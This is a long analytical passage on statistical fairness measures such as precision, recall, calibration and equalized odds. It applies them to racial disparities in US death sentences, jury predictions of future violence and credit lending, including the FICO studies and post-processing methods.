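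The bigger problem is that a reversal does not prove the defendant was innocent. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* notes that US appeals are generally limited to procedural errors and rarely end in exoneration. Among reversed death sentences that went to retrial, 7% of defendants were found innocent, 75% received a lesser sentence and 18% were sentenced to death again. Alesina and La Ferrara call a defendant "innocent" if the crime did not legally deserve death, even if the person committed it, so their test mostly concerns whether the punishment was justified, not whether courts convicted the right person. Even by this definition, the original sentences of the 18% sentenced to death again are hard to count as mistakes.

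The test also depends on who reviews the sentence. If higher courts share the trial courts' bias, they will leave some biased sentences in place and the test will understate the bias. If they give special help to minority defendants accused of killing white people, the test will overstate it. Alesina and La Ferrara expected any such help to come mainly from liberal judges, but the gap was 13 points in federal cases decided entirely by judges appointed by Republican presidents. This makes special help less likely, although the appointing president's party is only a rough guide to a judge's views.

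Cases with white victims could also differ in ways the data do not show. The most common aggravating circumstances, such as a previous felony conviction, did not explain the pattern, but courts described murders as "cold, calculated and premeditated" more often when the defendant and victim were of different races. Police or prosecutors could also have presented evidence in a biased way to an unbiased jury. Alesina and La Ferrara would still count that as bias in the justice system, but not as evidence that the jury used a lower threshold.

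### Unequal sentences among guilty people

Even perfect precision, where everyone sentenced to death is guilty, would not show whether courts unfairly reserved the sentence mostly for people who killed white victims.

The best-known evidence comes from a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, used it to challenge his sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) summarizes the results:

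| Defendant and victim | Prosecutors sought death | Sentenced to death |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |

Suppose all these defendants were guilty. With guilt as the positive label, precision would be 100% in every row, so predictive parity would hold. The last column would then show recall, the share of guilty people sentenced to death, which ranges from 1% to 22%. A test of equal recall would detect this difference.

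But that test also depends on the choice of groups. When cases are grouped only by the defendant's race, the death sentence rate is 4% for Black defendants and 7% for white defendants. The system then looks harsher toward white defendants because the Black group combines defendants accused of killing white people with the many more accused of killing Black people.

The raw rates do not account for how serious each murder was. In a model that adjusted for 39 nonracial factors, defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. The effect of the defendant's race was small, at 1.1 times. Baldus testified that race mattered most in cases of medium severity, where juries had a real choice. In those cases, 34.4% of defendants with white victims were sentenced to death, compared with 14.4% of those with Black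 victims.

If the lower rate had applied to both groups of cases, about 20 of every 34 death sentences in the white-victim cases would not have occurred. The dissenting justices similarly argued, in a passage reprinted by The Texas Observer (1988), that race was more likely than not to influence the decision.

McCleskey lost by five votes to four. The majority required proof that decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and held that statistics about other cases did not provide it. This reasoning does not show that the sentencing pattern was fair. The federal trial court had said that the study's questionnaires did not fully capture how serious each crime was and that some information was missing. These criticisms matter for the 4.3 figure because its accuracy depends on the factors it adjusts for.

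Appeals did not remove the disparity. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau tracked the Baldus cases to their final outcomes and found that defendants convicted of killing white people were 17 times as likely to be executed.

Even if the positive label is redefined as "deserves death", as Alesina and La Ferrara do, equal precision can hide unequal treatment. Suppose that 50 killers of white victims and 50 killers of Black victims deserve death under the law, and a court sentences 40 of the first group, 5 of the second, and nobody else to death. Precision is 100% in both groups, because the court's leniency toward the other 45 killers of Black victims affects only recall, which is 10% for their group and 80% for killers of white victims. Comparing recall would reveal this gap, but the court could close it by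 executing more people.

### Predictions of future violence

Juries in Texas and Oregon could impose a death sentence only if they found it probable that the defendant would commit violent crimes and pose "a continuing threat to society" (Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham, 2013, *Probability of Criminal Acts of Violence*). Four other states listed future violence as an aggravating factor that could justify a death sentence.

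A jury's prediction of whether a defendant will be dangerous can determine whether he lives. *Gazing into the Crystal Ball* (Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen, 1989) looked at 126 people whom Texas juries had convicted of capital murder but sentenced to life. In 107 of these cases, the jury had not agreed that the defendant would be dangerous. *Futures Past* (Roberts, 2022) describes a Texas prisoner whose lawyers argued that he had become a model prisoner in the 17 years since a jury judged him dangerous. The US Supreme Court and the state parole board both turned him down.

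Unlike guilt, future violence can be observed, at least while the person is alive. Researchers have followed people who left death row after their sentences were reduced and people sentenced to life. The table shows how many were violent in prison. The figures come from Reidy and colleagues, except those in the last row, which come from Marquart and colleagues.

| Prisoners followed | Violent, if the jury predicted violence | Violent, if it did not |
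|---|---|---|
| Texas, formerly on death row or sentenced to life | 5.5% of 90 | 7.5% of 107 |
| Federal prisoners | 5.9% of 34 | 5.3% of 38 |
| Oregon, sentenced to death or life | about 10% | about 10% |
| Texas, sentenced to life only | 21% of 19 | 12% of 85 |

The first two rows count serious assaults, while the Oregon and last rows use broader definitions of violence. The Oregon study covered 115 men for an average of 15.3 years. In the first three rows, a prediction of violence gave almost no information about who would be violent. The juries' predictions look more accurate in the last row, but the 21% represents only four people, so chance could explain the difference. Those juries were right in 76% of the 104 cases, but predicting that nobody would be violent would have been right in 87%.

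Expert witnesses do not seem to have done better. *A Shortcut to Death* cites a study of 155 capital cases in which experts predicted that the defendant would be dangerous. Reidy and colleagues give results for what appear to be the same 155 people, about eight of whom committed a serious assault. Some experts expressed complete confidence. James Grigson, a psychiatrist who testified in nearly a third of the Texas death row cases, told one jury that the defendant "absolutely will" kill again. If that counts as a score of 1, calibration requires everyone who receives that score to kill again.

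Randall Dale Adams, one of the people Grigson judged dangerous, was later released and is widely believed to have been innocent of the original murder.

### Why precision is so low

Violence of this kind is rare, which makes high precision difficult. As in the COMPAS example, the odds that a positive prediction is right equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. With a base rate of 10%, as in Oregon, the base-rate odds are 1/9. For half of the predictions of violence to be right, recall would have to be nine times the false positive rate, for example 90% and 10%. For precision to reach 10/11, the cut-off for someone who thinks a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, recall would have to be 90 times the false positive rate, for example 90% and 1%.

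When predicting rearrest, COMPAS had a ratio of true positive rate to false positive rate of 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. A tool with the same ratios for prison violence would have precision of about 15% to 20% at a base rate of 10%. Killings are rarer. Among 421 Texas death row prisoners in another study that Reidy and colleagues cite, 99.5% did not kill again. At a base rate of 0.5%, even a ratio of nine would give precision of only about 4%.

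The low base rate explains why precision was low, but not why it was no higher than the base rate. The Oregon juries' recall and false positive rate were about the same, so their predictions were no better than choosing people at random.

When the alternative to execution is life without parole, prison behavior is the relevant outcome for checking a prediction of violence, because the person will normally stay in prison. It is less relevant where a life sentence allows parole. Courts in Texas, Oregon and Virginia have allowed juries to consider danger to society at large, and good behavior under guard does not prove such a prediction wrong, because prison may have prevented violence that would have happened outside.

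Rare violence can still be serious. Of the 92 former death row prisoners in the Texas study, one killed a fellow prisoner and another killed someone after release. Marquart and colleagues ask whether these two killings could justify executing all 92, when nobody could identify the two killers in advance.

Another concern is that people who left death row may have been less dangerous than those who were executed. The 155 cases provide some evidence against this. They include 65 people who were eventually executed, about 5% of whom committed a serious assault in prison, roughly the same share as among the others.

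Equal precision would be easier to check for future violence than for guilt, but it would offer defendants little protection. If predictions of violence were right for 10% of the Black defendants and 10% of the white defendants labeled dangerous, they would satisfy predictive parity even though 90% of them were wrong. If juries' predictions were unrelated to later behavior, asking juries to be more cautious would lead them to label fewer people dangerous, but about 90% of those predictions would still be wrong.

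## Lending: whose recall, and what the records leave out

The guides mostly treat lending as a recall case. Repayment is the positive label here, so a false positive is a loan that ends in default. Unlike courts, lenders can calculate their precision, but they can't calculate recall because they never learn which of the people they refused would have repaid. It is also unclear whose interests make recall the priority.

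### Whose interests recall serves

For an applicant who would repay, recall is the chance of getting a loan. Makhlouf and colleagues put recall first with this applicant in mind, but concede that the lender wants the opposite. If a default loses four times what a repaid loan earns, then by the cut-off formula lending is profitable only when the applicant has at least an 80% chance of repaying. In the example of 100 loan applicants, a lender with this ratio would do best with a cut-off of 0.9, which gives recall of only 36%.

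Barr and colleagues put recall first because wrong predictions are costly. But the costlier mistake for a lender is usually a loan that ends in default, and avoiding defaults requires precision. So although both guides favor recall, only the argument about applicants supports that choice.

### What loan records leave out

Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for people who received one of the possible decisions. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender's records for the 100 applicants show that 42 of 60 borrowers repaid, but not whether the 40 people refused would have. If none of those 40 would have repaid, recall is 100% and the false positive rate is 31%. If all of them would have, recall is 51% and the false positive rate is 100%.

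This gap is why Makhlouf and colleagues recommend predictive parity for lending in one passage. But their diagram leads to that measure only if precision matters more than recall and the cut-off is fixed, and they say that in lending recall matters more and the cut-off is not fixed. The same branch of the diagram also rules out equal opportunity, which they usually recommend when recall matters more. Their argument shows that a lender can calculate predictive parity, but it doesn't show that the measure is fair.

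Even precision can be measured only at the current cut-off or a stricter one. The lender can calculate that a cut-off of 0.7 would have given 80% precision, because it has already lent to everyone above 0.7. It cannot do this for a cut-off of 0.3, or for a new model that would approve people the old one refused.

The lender can still use its records to compare how much recall each group would lose under a stricter cut-off, without knowing anything about the people it refused. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 would keep 32 of the 42 good borrowers in the first group of applicants, or 76%. In the second group, where 60 people score exactly 0.5, it would keep 16 of 46, or 35%.

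But equal precision in the records can hide a large gap in recall, as it would for the lender who looked only at addresses.

The terms of a loan can also affect whether the borrower repays it. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that a very high interest rate can make a borrower likely to default. If a lender charges one group a higher rate, that rate may partly explain the group's lower precision.

### Ways to fill the gap

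Lenders can estimate what would have happened to refused applicants, a practice called reject inference. In the first group, 90%, 70% and 50% of people repaid at the three approved scores. Extending that trend gives 30% and 10% at the two refused scores, or 8 people who would have repaid. This estimate is correct, but only because repayment rates in the example fall in a straight line across all five scores.

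Reject inference usually assumes that refused applicants would behave like approved applicants with the same recorded information. This assumption fails if loan officers knew something the data omit. Suppose officers interview 40 applicants with the same score and lend to the 20 they trust, of whom 14 repay. Of the other 20, only 6 would have repaid, so recall is 14 out of 20, or 70%. An analyst who sees only the scores would expect 14 of the refused applicants to repay and would estimate recall at 14 out of 28, or 50%. If officers interviewed one group more carefully than another, the analyst could find a gap in recall that does not exist.

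Another option is to use defaults on people's other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did for mortgage applicants. This assumes that those defaults indicate who would have defaulted on the loan in question. The two kinds of default can differ greatly in frequency. Hardt and colleagues report that a credit score of 620 corresponds to an 18% chance of default on any account, but only about a 2% chance on an individual new loan.

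Lending to a random sample of refused applicants requires weaker assumptions. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants in the same proportions as the first group, and so refuses 4,000. It then lends to 400 of those, chosen at random, on its usual terms, and 80 repay while 320 default. The lender can infer that about 800 of the 4,000 would have repaid, which gives a recall of 84%, plus or minus about three percentage points. If a default loses as much as a repaid loan earns, as a cut-off of 0.5 implies, the test costs the lender a tenth of its usual profit. To compare groups, the lender needs a large enough sample from each. The results may not hold if the economy changes.

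A lender that will not take this risk can still calculate bounds on recall. It might assume only that people below the cut-off are no more likely to repay than those exactly at it, half of whom repaid. Then at most 20 of the 40 people refused in the first group would have repaid, so recall is between 68% and 100%. In the second group it is between 82% and 100%. True recall is 84% in the first group and 92% in the second, but the lender could not tell whether equal opportunity holds because the ranges overlap.

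### The FICO case study

In the best-known test of fairness measures in lending, published in 2016, Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850, for Asian, white, Hispanic and black people. They counted someone as defaulting if the person fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, which means a default costs the lender about 4.6 times as much as refusing an applicant who would not default.

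| Rule | Requirement | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | None; the best cut-off for each group | 100% |
| Race blind | One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among people who would not default | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same, plus equal approval rates among people who would default | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

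Under the two most profitable rules, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Equal opportunity removed that gap at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit.

Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much because the score was most accurate for white people, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. It had to classify every group as poorly as the group for which the score was least accurate, partly by deciding at random on people with middling scores. Creditworthy applicants in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

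The study did not test predictive parity. Benger and Ligett (2026) tested it for black and white people in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, using statistics based on the same 2003 scores. They required both groups to have the same precision and the same false omission rate, which is the share of refused people who would have repaid.

| | Most accurate rule | Most accurate rule with both rates equal |
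|---|---|---|
| Precision, white people | 91% | 91% |
| Precision, black people | 79% | 91% |
| False omission rate, white people | 20% | 23% |
| False omission rate, black people | 13% | 23% |
| Correct predictions overall | 88.2% | 86.8% |

Accuracy falls only slightly, but far fewer black people get loans. Rearranging the equation that links a group's base rate p to its precision and false omission rate (FOR) gives the share approved:

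(p − FOR)/(PPV − FOR).

These figures imply that the share of black people approved falls by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, whatever their base rate, while the share of white people approved falls by at most about 4 points.

This result concerns the wide definition of predictive parity. A lender could equalize precision alone by making more high-risk loans to white people. Benger and Ligett also measure accuracy, which counts a default and a mistaken refusal as equally bad, so their figures can't be compared with the profits in the 2016 study.

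### When a loan harms the borrower

Neither study accounts for how a default affects the borrower. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modeled this effect in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They assume that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. Under that assumption, a loan raises a borrower's score on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

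The table applies these figures to the first group of 100 applicants. It also shows the lender's profit if a default loses four times what a repaid loan earns, counting the profit on one repaid loan as 1.

| Cut-off | Precision | Recall | Lender's profit | Average change in applicants' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 36% | +10 | +10.5 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 64% | 0 | +12 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 84% | −30 | +4.5 |
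| 0.3 | 60% | 96% | −80 | −12 |

The lender does best with a cutoff of 0.9, while applicants do best, on average, with 0.7. At 0.3, nearly everyone who would repay gets a loan, but the group ends up with lower scores than if nobody had borrowed. Applicants therefore benefit from precision too, though less than the lender does. Under the same assumptions, the 400 people given test loans at random would lose an average of 105 points each.

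Liu and colleagues ran their model on the 2003 credit scores of black and white people. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity led to so many bad loans that black people's average score fell. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, demographic parity did not lower their average, because the bank was more cautious with everyone. Equal opportunity and maximizing profit without a fairness constraint did not lower the average at either ratio.

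They also prove that equal opportunity can lower a disadvantaged group's average score in other circumstances. The risk is greatest when the group is small, because a bank that must equalize recall can either refuse more good applicants from the large group or lend more freely to the small one, and the second option usually costs less. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the bank's recall was already higher for that group.

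The model may understate the value of recall because it treats a refusal as harmless, when a refusal can leave someone without a home or a business. Liu and colleagues note that their model could include such harms. They also show that fairness constraints are more likely to help when a bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's scores, because it then lends that group too little. For anyone who can predict how loans will affect borrowers, they suggest the more direct approach of choosing the loans that most improve the disadvantaged group's average score within a limit on lost profit.

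### A Rawlsian argument for equal false positive rates

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, use the harm of default to argue for a particular fairness measure. They draw on earlier work by Buijsman and on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Their argument has four steps:

1. Fairness in lending is a matter of distributive justice, as Rawls understood it.
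2. The right measure is therefore the one that best tracks the financial position of the worst-off group.
3. Of the four possible outcomes of a loan decision, a loan that ends in default harms applicants most.
4. A bank should therefore equalize false positive rates across groups.

They acknowledge that Buijsman does not defend the choice of Rawls's theory. The evidence for the last step is also weaker than they suggest. They cite Liu and colleagues on the harm done by demographic parity and add that equal false positive rates avoid this harm, but Liu and colleagues did not test equal false positive rates.

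The last step can fail. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants, and 50% of A and 20% of B would repay. If both groups have a false positive rate of 20%, the lender approves 160 people in B who would repay and 160 who would default. Repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so B's average score falls by 12 points, while A's rises by 15. B has more people who would default, so the same false positive rate produces more defaults. Under predictive parity, the lender approves 77 people in B who would repay and 19 who would default, and B's average score rises by about 3 points.

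Equal false positive rates would not harm B if both were low enough, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp say that they should ideally be low. But B's low rate would then protect it, whatever the rate in A. If equal rates fail to maximize the worst-off group's financial position, they propose maximizing it directly, which fits Rawls's principle better. In the example, this means lending to people in B whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds, a cut-off that depends on the harm of default and not on any comparison with A.

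Selective labels are a further problem for their proposal, because a bank cannot calculate false positive rates from its own records.

### What the law requires

US law does not specify which fairness measure lenders must use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending by race, sex and several other characteristics. Makhlouf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of claim in US discrimination law. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic, while disparate impact means that a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. A lender that used separate cut-offs by race to equalize recall would risk a disparate treatment claim.

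In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Act, proposed stating that the Act does not cover disparate impact. On that reading, a racial gap in recall would not violate the Act unless the lender had treated people differently because of race. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015.

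The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Barr and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither bias nor fairness, but it does require technical documentation and instructions for use that describe how a high-risk system performs for specific groups. Lenders did not yet have to comply in December 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to credit scoring.

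## What it costs to enforce each measure, and who pays

After choosing a fairness measure, a lender or court must make its decisions satisfy that measure. The usual approach is post-processing, which changes the prediction model's scores or the cut-offs without changing the model itself.

Calibration is the easiest measure to impose, and it usually improves decisions. For each group, developers find the share of people at each score who had the positive label, then replace the score with that share. In Long's court example, a score of 8 would become 80% for white defendants and 60% for black defendants, so a court with an 80% cut-off would stop detaining black defendants who scored 8. Developers need to know each person's group and the outcomes of past cases to do this.

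Balanced AUC is harder to enforce. New cut-offs don't change a group's AUC, and neither does recalibration that keeps the group's members in the same order, so developers have to rank the members of one group more accurately or those of the other less accurately.

### Equalized odds and coin flips

Hardt and colleagues show how to turn any score into decisions that satisfy equalized odds:

1. For each group, plot recall against the false positive rate at every cut-off.
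2. Add the results that each group could reach by mixing two cut-offs at random. This makes every point below the group's curve available, down to the diagonal that represents guessing.
3. Keep only the points that every group can reach. At each false positive rate, the best available recall is that of the worst-predicted group.
4. Choose the point that does the least expected harm.
5. Use one cut-off for any group whose curve passes through that point, and a mix of two for the others.

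Groups A and B have the same curve, so they need different probability cut-offs (50% and 20%) but no randomness. Groups C and D do need it. Each has 500 applicants who would repay and 500 who would default, and the lender approves 400 good applicants and 100 future defaulters in C, but 300 and 100 in D. Suppose the lender has these options for C:

| Cut-off for C | Good applicants approved | Future defaulters approved |
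|---|---|---|
| Strict | 250 | 50 |
| Current | 400 | 100 |
| Lenient | 450 | 250 |

D's scores are not accurate enough to match C's current results. If the lender instead matches C to D's current results, it has to approve 300 good applicants and 100 future defaulters in C too, and no single cut-off does that. It therefore approves everyone in C above the strict cut-off and a random quarter of the 400 people between the strict and lenient cut-offs, which adds about 50 good applicants and 50 future defaulters.

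A hundred good applicants in C lose their loans, and nobody in D gains. If a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, the lender's profit falls by a third. Some people in C also get loans while others with a better chance of repaying do not.

Equal opportunity needs no coin flips. The lender could raise C's cut-off until 300 good applicants qualified, along with about 67 future defaulters. Equalized odds requires the lender to approve 100 future defaulters, because a lower false positive rate in C would also violate it.

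Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is close to the best possible, the adjusted decisions are close to the best that satisfy equalized odds. But those decisions may still be much worse than the unadjusted ones. The researchers recommend investing in better data first and adjusting decisions only when better data is no longer an option.

### When predictive parity excludes the best applicants

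*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) shows that no general method can equalize precision across groups for every calibrated score. For example, if everyone in one group has a score of 0.5 and everyone in another has 0.2, precision will be 50% in the first group and 20% in the second, whichever people the lender approves.

Where it is possible, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, work out the most profitable way to do it. Once the required precision is fixed, the average profit per approved applicant is fixed too. If that profit is positive, the lender wants to approve as many people as possible. Approving a whole group gives a precision equal to its base rate, so there are two cases:

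- If the required precision is above the group's base rate, the lender approves everyone above a cut-off.
- If it is below the base rate, the lender approves everyone *below* a cut-off and refuses the applicants most likely to repay.

Suppose 40 people in a small group have a 90% chance of repaying and 60 have a 50% chance. Approving everyone gives 66% precision, and any stricter cut-off gives more. To lower precision to 60% and match a larger group, the lender has to refuse some of the best applicants. It could approve all 60 people with a 50% chance and only 20 of the 40 with a 90% chance, since 48 of those 80 would repay.

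Baumann and colleagues call a rule fair within a group if everyone it selects has a higher chance of the positive label than everyone it leaves out. The most extreme violation is selecting the people whose chance is below a cut-off. A lender using such a rule would reject applicants because they are reliable, and those applicants would do better by looking riskier.

In one simulation, a lender earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so it profits on average from lending to anyone with more than a 30% chance of repaying.

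| | Lower-repayment group | Higher-repayment group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 39% | 60% |
| Precision with a 30% cut-off for both | 51% | 63% |
| Approved under predictive parity, groups of equal size | Above 44% | Above 8% |
| Approved under predictive parity, first group ten times as large | Above 37% | Below 84% |

When the lower-repayment group is much larger, changing its cut-off costs the lender more, so the lender accepts 56% precision in both groups, which is below the smaller group's base rate. In the smaller group, it refuses people who have more than an 84% chance of repaying and lends to people who will almost certainly default.

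Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, show that the best rule under predictive parity selects people above a cut-off in every group if one condition holds. The condition is that, when the cut-off based on the harm of errors is applied to every group, the lowest precision in any group is at least as high as the highest base rate in any group. This is always true when that harm-based cut-off is at least as high as every base rate.

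The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails in both simulated cases in the table, because 51% is below 60%, yet ordinary cut-offs are still best when the groups are the same size. Zeng and colleagues also prove that ordinary cut-offs stop being optimal if the condition fails and the less qualified group is a large enough majority. Their bound is cautious, because it requires that group to exceed 99% of applicants in the simulation, but excluding the best applicants is already the most profitable rule when the group makes up 91%.

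Zeng and colleagues built the condition into an algorithm, FairBayes-DPP. It estimates each person's chance of the positive label, then checks whether the condition holds. If it does, the algorithm searches for the group cut-offs that equalize precision with the least loss of accuracy. If not, they recommend a different fairness measure.

This gives some support to the guides' advice to use predictive parity when precision has priority. A high cut-off makes the condition easier to meet, as Baumann and colleagues showed with a model trained on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending. The base rates are 40% for white defendants and 49% for others. The first figure in each pair is for white defendants.

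| Worse mistake | Single cut-off | Precision with it | Cut-offs under predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless detention, 5.5 times as bad | 0.85 | 92%, 92% | 0.84, 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 65%, 68% | 0.52, 0.49 |
| Mistaken release, 5.5 times as bad | 0.15 | 42%, 50% | 0.27, 0.05 |

A court that mainly wants to avoid needless detention has to change very little, but one that mainly wants to avoid mistaken release has to detain almost every nonwhite defendant to bring precision down to 49%, while releasing more white defendants. Baumann and colleagues add that if the nonwhite group were much smaller, the best rule would release that group's highest-risk members.

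However, a high cut-off does not guarantee equal precision across groups. If 95% of one group would repay, a lender with an 80% cut-off could still fail to equalize precision, because it might be only 90% in another group. The fact that a measure is easy to impose is also not a reason to think that fairness requires it.

The wider version of predictive parity, which Barr and colleagues use, also requires equal negative predictive value. Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule satisfying both requirements is unfair within every group but one. Once precision is fixed, a group's negative predictive value depends on how many people the rule selects, so in the other groups the rule has to select a different number from the one that suits them best. For example, a lender might refuse a random share of the people above a group's cut-off. More groups make this unfairness worse, and sometimes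 no rule satisfies both requirements.

### Keeping calibration and equalizing one average

When a score is calibrated, two groups normally cannot have both the same average score among actual positives and the same average score among actual negatives. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, keep calibration and equalize only one of these averages, or one weighted combination of them. They do this by withholding individual estimates from a random share of the better-predicted group and giving those members the group's base rate as their score.

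In the first group of 100 loan applicants, good applicants have an average score of 0.66. Suppose another group has 50 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 50 with a 30% chance. Its base rate is 60%, and its good applicants average 0.75. If 60 randomly chosen members receive a score of 0.6 instead, the good applicants' average falls, also to 0.66. The scores are still calibrated, since about 60% of those 60 people would repay.

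But a lender with a cut-off of 0.7 would now refuse 30 of the 50 strongest applicants. Recall in their group would fall from 75% to 30%, compared with 64% in the first group. Equal average scores do not guarantee equal recall at the lender's cut-off. The average scores of the two groups' defaulters also move further apart, from 0.34 and 0.375 to 0.34 and 0.51.

Pleiss and colleagues criticize their own method because it makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and because it chooses at random whose information to discard. But they prove that no other calibrated method can equalize the same average with fewer errors, unless there is a better model for the worse-predicted group.

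They tried it on three datasets:

- **Income.** They equalized the average for high earners between men and women, but the gap for everyone else grew.
- **Heart disease.** They equalized a weighted combination of the two averages between middle-aged and older adults. This cost little, because the groups were nearly equal on it already.
- **COMPAS.** They could not equalize the average for people who did not reoffend, even by giving every white defendant the same score.

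In the thieves example, the method cannot equalize the two groups' average scores for people who do not reoffend. Those averages are 0.52 in the first group and 0.11 in the second, and giving everyone in the second group its base rate raises the second average only to 0.17. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates, and that better predictions for the worse-served group would help most.

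### Calibrated scores with equal recall at one cut-off

Reich and Vijaykumar removed the COMPAS error gap while keeping calibration. They equalized the error rates of decisions at one cut-off, not the average scores, so their result does not contradict Pleiss and colleagues.

Their method first finds the least harmful error rates that calibrated scores can produce. It then finds the most accurate calibrated scores that produce those rates, which requires changing some scores at random. Calibrated scores can produce a set of decisions only if, in every group, precision is at least as high as the cut-off and the share of negative predictions that are wrong is below it.

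This condition is hardest to meet when one mistake is far worse than the other, which is when the guides' question of whether precision or recall matters more has a clear answer. At a cut-off of 50%, B's precision of 50% under equalized odds is just high enough. At a cut-off of 10/11, B's precision would have to be at least 91%. Better predictions make the condition easier to meet.

In a loan simulation, Reich and Vijaykumar used a US household survey to predict who would be able to pay rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. They equalized only recall between people with at most a secondary education and people with more, and assumed that a bad loan costs ten times as much as refusing a good applicant.

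| Scores | Recall, more educated | Recall, less educated | False positive rate, more educated | False positive rate, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 79.5% | 66.1% | 34.1% | 25.5% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated, equal recall | 72.7% | 72.7% | 29.9% | 33.9% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate without sensitive data | 60.3% | 51.8% | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.591 |

Equalizing recall raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Calibration did not add to that loss, because using separate cut-offs to equalize recall gave the same loss and error rates. Leaving out sensitive data such as demographic details cost the lender more and reduced recall for both groups.

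More-educated applicants who would have repaid were also worse off, as their chance of a loan fell by about 7 percentage points. Recall rose for less-educated applicants, but more of those who could not repay received loans too. If default harms borrowers, the adjustment harms some members of the group it was meant to help.

### Leaving some decisions to someone else

Canetti and colleagues avoid the conflict by letting the system pass some cases to a separate process. Among the cases it still decides, precision, negative predictive value and both error rates can all be equal across groups.

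In the thieves example, one group has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. The system could defer 90 professionals from the first group and 90 amateurs from the second, which would leave it 10 of each to decide in both groups. It would then have 90% precision, 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate in each group.

This works because the remaining people have the same base rate in both groups. But the system has deferred 180 of its 220 cases, all professionals in one group and all amateurs in the other. If judges then detain the professionals and release the amateurs, the original gap in error rates returns. Deferral helps if the second process has better information, for example from interviews. Otherwise it mainly moves the problem to that process, and the people deferred may face delays.

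### Mapping the trade-off

A decision-maker can also narrow a gap without closing it. In a May 2026 paper, Wilms and Heitz plot each possible rule's benefit to the decision-maker against a fairness score, such as the gap in recall. The best rules form a Pareto frontier, where improving either benefit or fairness means giving up some of the other.

Every rule on the frontier provably uses a separate cut-off for each group. To find the frontier, an analyst can try a fine grid of cut-offs for each group and discard every combination that another beats. The analyst needs only the distribution of risk in each group, not a prediction for every individual.

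Here is such a map for groups A and B, assuming false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Each row gives the cut-offs that produce the fewest mistakes for that gap.

| Gap in recall | Recall in A | Recall in B | Wrong decisions out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 points | 80% | 51% | 337 |
| 15 points | 76% | 61% | 345 |
| None | 68% | 68% | 370 |

Closing the first half of the recall gap adds 8 mistakes, and closing the second half adds another 25. Someone who sees only the first and last rows might reject equal recall because it adds too many mistakes, and miss the option of closing only half the gap.

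Under predictive parity and some other fairness measures, the frontier can include rules that select people below a cut-off. In one simulation, Wilms and Heitz assumed that a positive decision helps people with the positive label and harms everyone else, as a treatment with severe side effects might. They measured the gap in average benefit between two groups. Along most of the frontier, including the point with no gap, the best rule selected one group's less suitable members first.

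Wilms and Heitz also compared their frontier with an existing learning algorithm on US income data. The algorithm did not have access to the protected attribute, but when it reduced the gap in selection rates, it still came close to applying a different cut-off to each group. They ask whether the law should treat such a system differently from one with explicit group cut-offs. Their frontier could also help courts decide whether a less discriminatory rule was available. But it handles only one fairness score at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds.

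### Who bears the cost

| Method | Decision-maker | Better-predicted group | Worse-predicted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recall through group cut-offs | Makes costlier mistakes | May lose correct positive decisions | Gains correct positive decisions but also false positives |
| Equalized odds with coin flips | Cannot use its more accurate predictions | Some members lose out at random | May see no change |
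| Calibration with one equal average | Gets less informative scores | Random members lose their own scores | No change |
| Deferral | Pays for a second process | Deferred members wait | Deferred members wait |

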